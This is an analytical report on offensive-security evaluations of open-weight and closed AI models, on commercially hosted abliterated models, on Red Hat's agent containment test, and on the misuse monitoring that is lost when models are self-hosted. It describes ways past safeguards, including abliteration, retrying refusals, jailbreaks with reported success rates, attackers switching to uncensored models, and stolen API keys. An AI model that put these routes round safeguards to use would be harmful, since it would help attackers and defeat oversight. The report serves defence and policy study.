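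A four-month lag can mean a large difference in ability. Two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with February's closed models, but a practitioner whose request was refused in June may have been using a much stronger model. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

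### Kimi K3 and newer models

Kimi K3, which Andrew Ng's team used alongside GLM-5.2, narrowed the gap but did not close it. AISI tested it jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose report, CAISI (2026), compares it with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models. One of the tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores.

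| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that ran arbitrary code, of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code in V8, the most serious outcome on that benchmark.

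Irregular, a commercial evaluator, came to a similar conclusion with different tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, but that it solved none of its open-ended research problems on real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying reliable over a long run.

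Irregular self-hosted Kimi K3, which few security teams could do. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits per parameter the weights would take about 1.4 terabytes, nearly four times the size of the compressed GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used.

Later results don't show the gap steadily closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on the cyber capability index from Epoch AI, a research organization, but only matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. The evaluation company Vals AI found a smaller difference on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals, compared with 81% for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only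 through restricted access.

In the harder of Vals' two scenarios, the models had to break into one company to reach another's systems. DeepSeek achieved 21 of the 31 goals there, and the OpenAI model achieved 27. If the totals weight both scenarios equally, DeepSeek did slightly better on the easier one, scoring about 78% to the OpenAI model's 75%. This fits AISI's finding that open-weight models fall furthest behind on long attacks.

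Closed models have since moved further ahead on at least one test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger defences and no planned route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, although a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI reported results only for OpenAI models, so it's unclear how an open-weight model would do, but Kimi K3's single success on the much easier network isn't encouraging.

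### Cost per task

Open-weight models are usually cheaper, but the savings vary widely. On the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI calculated average costs of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 versus $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 versus $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attack run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

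These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, and someone who buys hardware would have quite different costs. The per-task averages also leave out tasks that only one model could solve. On those tasks, a cheaper model might use up its budget and still fail.

Saving nine dollars on one refused task hardly matters beside an analyst's time, but price matters more to a company that scans all its code every week or wants to run an attack simulation many times. Vals' DeepSeek runs cost $2 to $3 each, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to solve Zero Energy, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. No open-weight model has been reported to solve Zero Energy, so there is no open-weight cost to compare.

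### Tests by security companies

Practitioners have run tests closer to their own work, mostly on web applications. Many of them sell the kind of service they tested, and they choose what counts as a success.

For the security consultancy TrustedSec, McGrath (2026) ran six open-weight models on a local server and tested them against OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop for security training (*Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*). Each model had a tool for sending web requests, another for encoding text, and five to ten turns to exploit a flaw. Across 100 attempts at each of eight challenges, the models' pass rates ranged from 85.4% to 98.5%.

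Gemma 4 31B scored highest in McGrath's tests, although its stock version had succeeded only once in 150 runs for David and Gervais, who used different tasks and a different scaffold. The pass rates were also too high for the models to have refused often, even though McGrath openly asked them to exploit something.

The high scores may overstate the models' skill. All six models already knew about Juice Shop from their training. One challenge, with a pass rate of 98.5%, was meant to require forging a login token, but the models got in another way and reused a valid token. The scoring program checked only for the expected output, so it counted these runs as passes.

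McGrath concludes that the models fail at exploits with many dependent steps. Qwen 3.5 27B failed in all 256 attempts to extract data from a database, and McGrath then dropped those challenges. But that evidence comes from one model in a setup without memory. Another challenge, which every model failed, was impossible with the tools supplied. Claude Code, which had a much better scaffold and could write its own scripts, solved all the challenges in under ten minutes.

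SRLabs, which sells code reviews, tried a much smaller model on ordinary applications. Nohl ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, on a MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory, and each application took less than 90 minutes. On a financial dashboard, Qwen and the larger open-weight model GLM-5 each reported 49 findings, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 43. On a voting application, Qwen reported 34, Claude 26 and GLM-5 19.

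These are raw counts, and a model can raise its count by reporting things that aren't vulnerabilities. Nohl says penetration testers and developers checked the quality of the findings, but he doesn't publish how many they confirmed. The test therefore shows that a model running on a laptop can produce a useful list of leads, but not that it finds more real bugs than Claude.

*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, avoided this problem by scoring models on 15 known bugs in Fider, an open-source application for collecting user feedback. Fider's maintainers had published the fixes after the models' training data ended. The researchers' company, Hacktron, sells AI penetration testing and is an OpenAI partner. Eight models searched the code in Hacktron's scaffold, with no internet access. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5 in Codex and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

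| Model | Scaffold | Bugs found, of 15 | Critical or high-severity bugs found, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hacktron | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hacktron | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hacktron | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hacktron | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 6 | 4 |
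| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 5 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 3 | 2 |

Hacktron's test is the most useful of the company tests for someone choosing between an open-weight model and a standard coding agent. GLM-5.2 in Hacktron's specialized scaffold found as many bugs as GPT-5.5 in Codex, including one more serious bug. But the test covered a single application, and Hacktron reports one score per model, so differences of one or two bugs could easily be chance. Hacktron also has an interest in showing that its scaffold beats Codex and Claude Code.

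Opus 4.8 found fewer bugs than the older Sonnet 4.6 and two of the open-weight models. Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that guardrails interfered, or that extra reasoning led it to discard real findings. They don't report any refusal messages, so this is a guess. If guardrails were the cause, Opus's score measures what customers receive, which may be less than the model could do.

### How much a scaffold helps

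Hacktron's scaffold gives models separate jobs for finding and validating bugs, and tracks which parts of the code they have covered. It raised GPT-5.5's total from seven bugs to 11, but Opus 4.8's only from five to six. A good scaffold can thus let an open-weight model compete with a closed model running in ordinary agent software, though GPT-5.5 was still well ahead when both models used the same scaffold.

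Nohl found that better instructions helped the larger models more. When SRLabs split one long set of instructions for the financial dashboard into focused steps, Claude's findings rose from 22 to 43 and GLM-5's from 28 to 54, while the small Gemma 4 26B's rose only from 12 to 17. The findings are again unconfirmed, but the counts don't suggest that a scaffold eliminates the differences between models.

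Better software around the model can help most when the model knows what to do but fails to do it. According to eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026*, Tarun Koyalwar of the security vendor ProjectDiscovery found many such failures, and the leading open-weight models did nearly as well as closed ones under identical testing. McGrath, for example, saw one model that could describe how to open another customer's shopping basket but kept requesting its own. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar argues that one can learn almost nothing about such behaviour from a solve rate alone.

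A model also has to be capable enough to use the scaffold. APNIC reports that a small version of Qwen 3.5 couldn't run Niels Provos' workflow for finding vulnerabilities, so he used GLM 5.1 on its developer's servers. As Nohl points out, Provos used Claude models for his best-known result, rediscovering a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, and tried GLM on a different target.

Elaborate instructions may become less important as models improve. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes how Winfunc used open models to find six vulnerabilities in the NGINX web server while removing parts of its own scaffold. Newer models could work out on their own how to trace a flaw through the code. Winfunc's software still assigned the jobs, removed duplicates and checked the findings.

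### Comparing what each model delivers

CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, and AISI did the same for Zero Energy. Ordinary customers have those safeguards on, so the useful comparison for them is between the tasks the closed service will finish, after refusals and fallback routing, and those the open-weight model will finish.

If refusals are unrelated to difficulty, the share of tasks a model finishes is the share it accepts multiplied by its success rate on the tasks it attempts. Suppose a closed model would succeed on 80% of a practitioner's tasks if it attempted them all, but refuses 40% of them, while an open-weight model would succeed on 55% and refuses 5%.

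| Hypothetical choice | Calculation | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, no fallback | 0.60 × 0.80 | 48% |
| Open-weight model | 0.95 × 0.55 | 52% |
| Closed model, with fallback that accepts half the refused tasks and succeeds on 60% of those | 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 | 60% |
| Closed model, with refused tasks sent to the open-weight model | 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.55 | 69% |

The weaker open-weight model does slightly better than the closed model if the closed service offers no fallback. The closed model would do better if it refused fewer than about 35% of the tasks, or if it had a decent fallback. Using the closed model and switching to the open-weight one only for refused tasks works best, so refusals are a much better reason to add an open-weight model than to abandon the closed one.

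In practice, refusals and difficulty are probably related, because exploit development is both harder and more likely to trigger safeguards. Without a fallback, the closed model would finish 60% of the tasks if its refusals included every task it would have failed anyway, but 40% if it refused only tasks it could have done. The open-weight model refuses few tasks, so it would finish between 50% and 55% regardless of which ones it refused.

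Whether an open-weight model is more useful than a closed one therefore depends on the kind of work. Opus 5, tested by Anthropic without deployment classifiers, succeeded on more than 99% of dual-use and benign requests, so a closed model could keep nearly all its advantage on such work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the advanced exploit requests, so even a mediocre open-weight model might complete more of them. Stock open-weight models don't seem to refuse much of this work. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits for CAISI, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

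But a model that doesn't refuse a task may still be unable to do it. If safeguards blocked ExploitBench tasks at random, they would have to block about 58% before the leading closed models' average score fell to Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 produced no exploits that run arbitrary code in V8, so no refusal rate would make it the better choice for those. A practitioner who needs such an exploit would have to get vetted access to a closed model or write it by hand.

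### Missed bugs and false findings

The calculation gives every unfinished task the same weight, but a missed bug can do more harm than a refusal. A practitioner knows the work isn't done when a model refuses it, but may release the software believing it is safe if the model's review misses a serious bug.

Every open-weight model in Hacktron's test missed a critical flaw in Fider that let an attacker take over an account without logging in. GPT-5.5 found it in Hacktron's scaffold but not in Codex, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 missed it too. Pedhapati and colleagues say that a run that misses the one critical bug "doesn't count for much", however many lesser ones it finds. DeepSeek V4 found six of the seven serious bugs, which is less impressive by that standard.

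Models can also find a bug and misjudge it. In SRLabs' voting application, anyone could read the ballot results without logging in. Qwen rated this as low severity and GLM-5 as critical. Three times, Qwen rated the handling of one-time passwords as secure where GLM-5 found real problems. GLM-5 also caught the exposure of bank identifiers in the financial dashboard, which Claude and Qwen both missed. Only two of the 53 vulnerability categories across the two applications were found by all four models. An open-weight model may therefore be worth running as a second reviewer even when the closed model hasn't refused anything.

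False findings affect the cost more than the danger. If an analyst needed half an hour to check each of Qwen's 49 findings on the dashboard, that would take over 24 hours, compared with less than 90 minutes for the scan. A cheaper model can easily cost more overall if it produces many more false alarms. Neither SRLabs nor Hacktron reports a false-finding rate for each model, so it isn't possible to tell from their tests how often this happens. GLM-5 also referred to output files from security tools that didn't exist, which would be a serious fault in a report to a client.

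Some scaffolds try to filter out such errors. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has separate agents try to disprove each finding, and it recommends designing the system so that any model can do the work. Another check is to test the model on fixed versions of the same software, where any successful attack it reports is probably an error. Enclave, which sells AI hacking agents, included four fixed targets in its test (Tsarimi, 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*). DeepSeek broke into all 11 vulnerable targets and none of the fixed ones, and its accepted runs cost $4.65 in total. When Enclave checked the commands, only six of the successes had followed the planned attack.

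The other five were still real break-ins that a penetration tester would want to know about, but they don't show that the model could exploit the intended flaws. Checking is easiest when the refused step was proof of trigger, because the analyst can run the result, and a weaker model's failed attempts mostly waste time. An open-ended code review has no such test for bugs the model didn't report.

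## Refusal-removed models sold and used for security testing

The open-weight models in those tests were stock models, as were the ones practitioners mentioned after being refused. But some defenders use models modified to remove refusals. Since August 2026, they have been able to rent a large one from Abliteration AI, a start-up in Palo Alto, instead of running it themselves.

### Abliteration AI's hosted models

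The company's main model is an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, whose developer also made the GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face used. Customers can use it through a web browser or from their own software, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. On its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company says programs that already call OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can switch by changing one web address. Someone whose request Claude has refused could therefore redirect that task within minutes. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so renting it also means customers don't need hardware that most security teams lack. But their prompts still go to an outside company, so anyone who can't send code or evidence elsewhere can't use the service.

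The home page is aimed at red teams, trust-and-safety departments, machine-learning researchers, defence contractors and companies that generate training data. Its code also contains search-engine keywords, including "claude refused prompt alternative" and "unfiltered ai chat". The company evidently hopes to attract both people whose requests an AI has just refused and people who want a chatbot without limits, though the keywords don't show which of them pay.

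In *Build the cyber tooling other models refuse*, the company lists exploit development, malware analysis, detection rules and incident investigation as uses for security teams, and claims that safety-trained models refuse all of this work. That claim is too broad, because Hugging Face decoded an intruder's payloads and investigated an incident with a stock model, and the competition study found no refusals in log analysis. The company's example is a request to list the users of a corporate network for an authorized penetration test, with a reference number for the job. An unnamed provider refuses the request. The abliterated model answers it, but would do so without the reference number too, because it never refuses.

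The company also says that removing the refusals leaves the model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which abliterated GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the model originally refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but that its refusal rate fell to 6%. The altered model matched the original on science questions and lost only a few per cent on some of the cyber tests, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. These results make the company's claim plausible, but Anthropic tested its own altered copy, not the company's. In the paired experiment, altered copies of different models ranged from much better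 than the original to nearly unusable.

If the ability carries over, customers are renting a strong model. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Claude Mythos Preview's 56. Tom's Hardware is somewhat suspicious of Anthropic's report because the company sells closed models and is calling for regulation. But the US government's CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 among the most cyber-capable open-weight models.

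On October 23, Abliteration AI added a cheaper model based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reports that the company advertised it to "product owners and defenders" who need the most cyber-capable models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is weaker than GLM-5.3 at the hardest work. In Anthropic's test of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did, though Abliteration AI used a later build. For easier work, defenders may not need an altered version, because the stock DeepSeek model broke into all 11 of Enclave's vulnerable targets.

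### Rules that the customer sets

Abliteration AI responds to safety concerns with a moderation layer called Policy Gateway. The customer writes rules, and the gateway applies them to allow, refuse, rewrite or redact each request, or escalate it to a person. It records a reason for each decision in the customer's logging system. For example, a consultancy could permit exploit code on a project where it has written authorization and block it on all others.

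This has a real advantage over a provider's classifier, because the consultancy knows whether a job is authorized and the classifier can't determine that. But the controls are voluntary, so an attacker can write a rule that allows everything or not use the gateway at all. The gateway is also a separate purchase, according to another of the company's pages, *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, so access to the model doesn't automatically include the audit trail the company promises to security teams.

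The company does set a few limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and SC Media reports that the company is working on preventing violence. But Wright recounts that when TechCrunch tested the service, the model agreed to write code for stealing saved Chrome passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

The company also has no robust way of checking who its customers are. According to Fame Systems, a German technology site, it argues that identity checks are poor at separating legitimate use from abuse and that access barriers could shut out smaller providers. The first point is partly right, because a verified penetration tester can still misuse a tool. But a check would deter some people who don't want to be identified, and it would give investigators somewhere to start. The company says it investigates abuse and can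 suspend accounts, but it doesn't store prompts or replies from ordinary use, so it may have little evidence to examine.

Devon, a co-founder, defends the service by saying that defenders must model bad actors to "move as fast as possible". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likens abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. The comparison suggests that the models are inclined to do harm, but the evidence doesn't show this, since two of the four altered models in the paired experiment took no unsafe actions. Yoon's prediction doesn't depend on the comparison, because a model that does whatever a customer asks is dangerous when the customer intends harm. Devon explains why a defender might need such a model, but not why the company should sell it to people it hasn't checked.

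The October launch came in the same week that researchers disclosed two major vulnerabilities in PHP, the language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Attackers and site owners checking their patches could both use a working exploit, so the same model could help either group.

### Red Hat's containment test

Roy Belio, of the software company Red Hat, needed a model without refusals to test whether a platform could contain an AI agent that was following hostile instructions. He describes the test in *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models*, which Red Hat published in May 2026. He sent 91 adversarial prompts to three configurations of an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw. The first had no protective controls, the second ran the agent's tools in a separate container with restricted network access, and the third added a filter for manipulated input.

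Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt Belio tried. If he had run the experiment on either, no attack would have succeeded in any of the three configurations, even the one without protection, so he would have measured the model's safety training and learned nothing about the platform. The platform still needs testing because a company can't assume the model will always refuse. An attacker may find wording that gets past its training, or someone may later replace the model.

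A model that refuses only some prompts would also have distorted the results. Qwen3-80B, for instance, cooperated with 83% of the prompts in one category. If Belio had discarded the refusals and scored the rest, he would probably have lost a disproportionate share of the most blatant attacks, which are among those the platform has to stop. He had also divided the 91 prompts among 15 kinds of probe, or about six each, so one or two refusals could have changed a result considerably.

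Belio settled on an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which refused nothing. With no controls in place, its attempts to steal credentials succeeded between 50% and 67% of the time, depending on the probe. Moving the tools to a separate container reduced that to zero. Attempts to plant instructions in the agent's own memory or configuration files sometimes succeeded in all three setups. He would have missed this weakness if the model had refused to try.

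A fixed script of attack commands could have tested some of the same controls without a language model. But when one of the agent's commands failed, the model read the error and tried something else, which a fixed script wouldn't do. Belio expects abliteration to make a model reason worse and hallucinate more, and a weak attacker makes a platform look safer than it is. This 35-billion-parameter model stole no credentials, but a more capable agent might have. Red Hat also sells the platform, although Belio reports where its controls failed.

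The case is the clearest published example of a named defender choosing an altered model because other models had refused. It fits the third test of displacement awkwardly, because Belio was selecting a component for an experiment, not trying to finish work on a service he already used. Looser rules on a closed service might not have been enough for him, since he needed a model that would accept every prompt. Most defenders don't need that, because someone confirming a bug, for example, needs only one working demonstration and can get it from a stock model that occasionally refuses.

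### Models trained for security work

Models fine-tuned for security, such as the WhiteRabbitNeo family, differ from abliterated models because the further training adds knowledge, while abliteration only removes refusals. SC Media reports that some cybersecurity firms see value in uncensored models for advanced red-teaming while others prefer to fine-tune existing models, but it does not name any of the firms.

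The preference for fine-tuning makes sense for a company with its own examples of good work, because it can teach the model its methods and report format. If the training also reduces refusals, the model is uncensored too, and the same concerns about misuse apply. A fine-tuned model's ability also depends on its base model, so one built on an older base may be worse at security work than a newer general model. No practitioner who has described a switch in detail reports moving to a security fine-tune. WhiteRabbitNeo is therefore evidence that such models are available, but not that refusals drive defenders to them.

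### Does defenders' use normalize removing safeguards?

One objection to services like Abliteration AI's is that defenders who use them help make safeguard removal normal. Security teams have money and good reasons to buy, so their demand could keep suppliers in business. Open use of abliterated models by well-known companies may also reduce the stigma of the practice. Attackers can then use the suppliers' models. The objection holds only if attackers are using these models and defenders' money or reputation makes more of them available than there would otherwise be.

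There is good evidence that attackers use uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 52 web applications and 229 open-source applications built on such models, and 32 related listings on three underground forums. Experienced forum users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. The models would have refused little. In a 2026 counter-terrorism benchmark, two models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests.

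Lin and colleagues set out to find abuse, so their study can't show how defenders' use compares with criminals'. A security team running a model privately wouldn't appear in their sources. They also class "cybersecurity hacking" as a criminal use, so they could count an application that helps authorized penetration testers as evidence of crime. Much of what they found was unrelated to security. Erotic role-play and uncensored chat were common, and people would still want uncensored models for those uses even if every defender stopped using them.

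Attackers who can tolerate some failures may not need an altered model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that two simple techniques got past the stock model's safeguards 64% and 92% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Abliteration, also a simple technique, worked 100% of the time. It makes a model more convenient and reliable for an attacker.

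### What the counts of models show

WXXI News reported that the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew tenfold, from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), written for the AI security company Alice, reports millions of downloads. Neither figure shows who uses the models. Rising demand from defenders could account for both, but so equally could demand from criminals, hobbyists or people who want erotic fiction.

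The numbers also depend heavily on which models people count. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models, far more than the 600 abliterated ones that Hugging Face listed in 2024. Their category is much wider and includes models that people had fine-tuned, merged or compressed, and some that never had safeguards. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads, and nobody had removed anything from it. Their figure and the 6,000 measure different things, so the lower number doesn't show that supply fell.

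Easier tools are a better-documented cause of the growth. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that altering a model once took a senior data scientist at a leading AI laboratory but can now be done by someone with a $400 laptop. One program, Heretic, automates the process and can finish in a few minutes. The law firm Akerman reports that Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the *Financial Times* he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He was acting on his objection to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, not on demand from security companies. He is working to keep his tool available even if sites such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down.

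Tom's Hardware, by contrast, describes the abliterated models on Hugging Face as mainly intended to help with simulated red-teaming, which would mean that defenders' needs explain much of the supply. But the article gives no data to support this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the role-play applications that Lin and colleagues found or with Weidmann's own account of his motives.

### Where defenders' money could matter

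Defenders' money probably has little effect on the supply of downloadable models, because volunteers make them cheaply and give them away. Even a large model isn't very expensive to alter. ITmedia reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to abliterate GLM-5.3. Once someone publishes the altered weights, others can copy them without repeating the work. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other leading platforms, so losing one host or one group of users wouldn't remove them.

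Hosting a large model, by contrast, costs money for as long as the service runs. If security companies provide most of Abliteration AI's income, they help keep a capable uncensored model available to customers whose identity nobody has properly checked, including attackers who couldn't run GLM-5.3 themselves. This is the most convincing version of the normalization argument, but it depends on who the customers are. Press reports on the company don't give customer numbers or the share of its revenue that comes from security work.

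The effect on stigma is harder to judge. Red Hat published Belio's test on its developer site as ordinary engineering, and he notes that people in the field call the approach a "crash test dummy". Abliteration AI uses similar professional language, with the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Both could make altered models seem more acceptable to a cautious employer. But after the company's launch, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it "alarming" that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without regulation. Nobody seems to have measured whether security teams' attitudes have changed. The practitioner techtipsy moved to open-weight models out of anger at refusals, but still mentioned abliterated ones only as something criminals use.

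How defenders use these models therefore matters more than whether they use them. Belio ran his model on infrastructure his company controlled, which gave attackers access to nothing new. A security firm that rents from a host without identity checks helps pay for a service that attackers can also use.

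## What monitoring is lost when the agent is self-hosted

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer can't see how anyone uses it. The provider of a closed model can review the traffic on its service, and it looks both for customers who misuse the model, for example to break into someone else's network, and for agents that exceed their instructions while working for honest customers. A defender who moves to a self-hosted model loses both kinds of monitoring. The company can still watch its own agent closely, but that doesn't replace an outside check.

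### Monitoring for misuse

The provider of a frontier coding agent can inspect whatever the model reads and writes, including file contents and command output. Classifiers can block a request immediately, and investigators can later look for patterns across many sessions. Anthropic's penalties include warnings, suspension and termination of access (Anthropic, 2026). Its investigators also share some of their findings with authorities and other companies.

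Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earlier figure comes from the January edition of the same page, Anthropic (2026).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |

These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so most of the bans may be unrelated to hacking. About 11% of appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026, compared with 3% in the previous half-year. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 42,000 successful appeals came from security practitioners, which would give some idea of how often it mistakes defenders for attackers.

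Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. Two-thirds (560) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move through networks they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, then used the results to update its classifiers.

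When people run an open-weight model themselves, its developer has no accounts to ban and no traffic to learn from. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for weapons, told Moonshot and heard nothing back. Even if Moonshot fixed the weakness in a later version, people could keep running the copies they already had. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that once a model's weights are released, usage monitoring is harder to enforce and nobody can withdraw the model.

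Renting an open-weight model falls somewhere in between. The hosting company could monitor the traffic but may choose not to. Abliteration AI, for example, doesn't store prompts from ordinary use.

### Attackers' exposed logs

Providers decide what to publish about misuse of their own models, so outside evidence is valuable. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of AI logs that attackers had left exposed. The logs came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. Axios, which had early access to the study, reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the attackers used mostly closed models.

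That finding doesn't show what most attackers use, because Talos studied the records that cloud-based tools leave behind, which favours closed models. Talos could also find only attackers who had carelessly exposed their files, and it gives no total number of attackers or logs. The study does establish that some attackers rely heavily on closed models. In one operation, an AI assistant performed more than 4,200 actions over two sessions, mostly against live video and AI services.

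Talos concluded that the models' guardrails gave little protection, because most attackers got them to comply without any sophisticated technique. Some refusals came too late. One man with little programming knowledge asked a model to build tools for flooding a target with traffic. The model had already supplied the basic tools by the time his real purpose became clear and it began to object repeatedly. The man seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that he could use in an attack.

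Other refusals were firm and sensible. The model refused an apparent novice who wanted to test a company's systems, and requested a written scope or a link to a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. In another case, a model agreed to confirm findings that needed only read access but wouldn't change anything on a live system. One researcher, who appeared to be legitimate, had written down exactly which systems the programme allowed him to test. The model cooperated throughout and helped him document more than 40 findings. At least on the models in these logs, the guardrails let many attackers through without necessarily stopping honest researchers.

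Talos often couldn't tell the two groups apart. Even with whole conversations to read, its analysts found it hard to tell whether someone had a real client or had invented one. A provider's investigators face the same difficulty, so they won't always recognize misuse even if more traffic stays on a monitored service.

A Spanish-speaking attacker in the study switched models much as the defenders did. He was looking for flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, and the first model refused to help. After spending a lot of time trying to change its answer, he moved to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. In at least one instance, his agent then copied an application's database, with records of over 1,300 users. Talos doesn't say how the second model had been altered or who hosted it. If it ran on the attacker's own hardware, the first model's refusal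 had led him to a setup where no provider could see the theft or ban him for it.

### Saxe's case for monitored access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) thinks monitoring should allow providers to refuse less. He wants strong cyber capabilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He argues that restricting closed models denies attackers little, because they already have capable open-weight ones, while defenders would gain more from access because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe also expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models, because dedicated teams would monitor and block them.

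The Talos logs and Anthropic's bans count against that last claim. Neither source can show what share of attackers use closed models, but some plainly do despite the monitoring. A provider with many attackers on its service has more misuse to catch, but it would also give those attackers better tools if it relaxed its restrictions. Saxe's proposal therefore depends on how quickly the provider catches them.

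Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) suggests that this can take too long. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The activity appeared to come from the customers who owned the keys, which probably made it harder to spot. In one of the ShinyHunters breaches, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

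A ban weeks later can't undo a theft like that, but it can interrupt the next one. Anthropic says it contacted victims and authorities to limit the damage. The company can only describe the misuse it found, and it says it chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how much misuse it missed.

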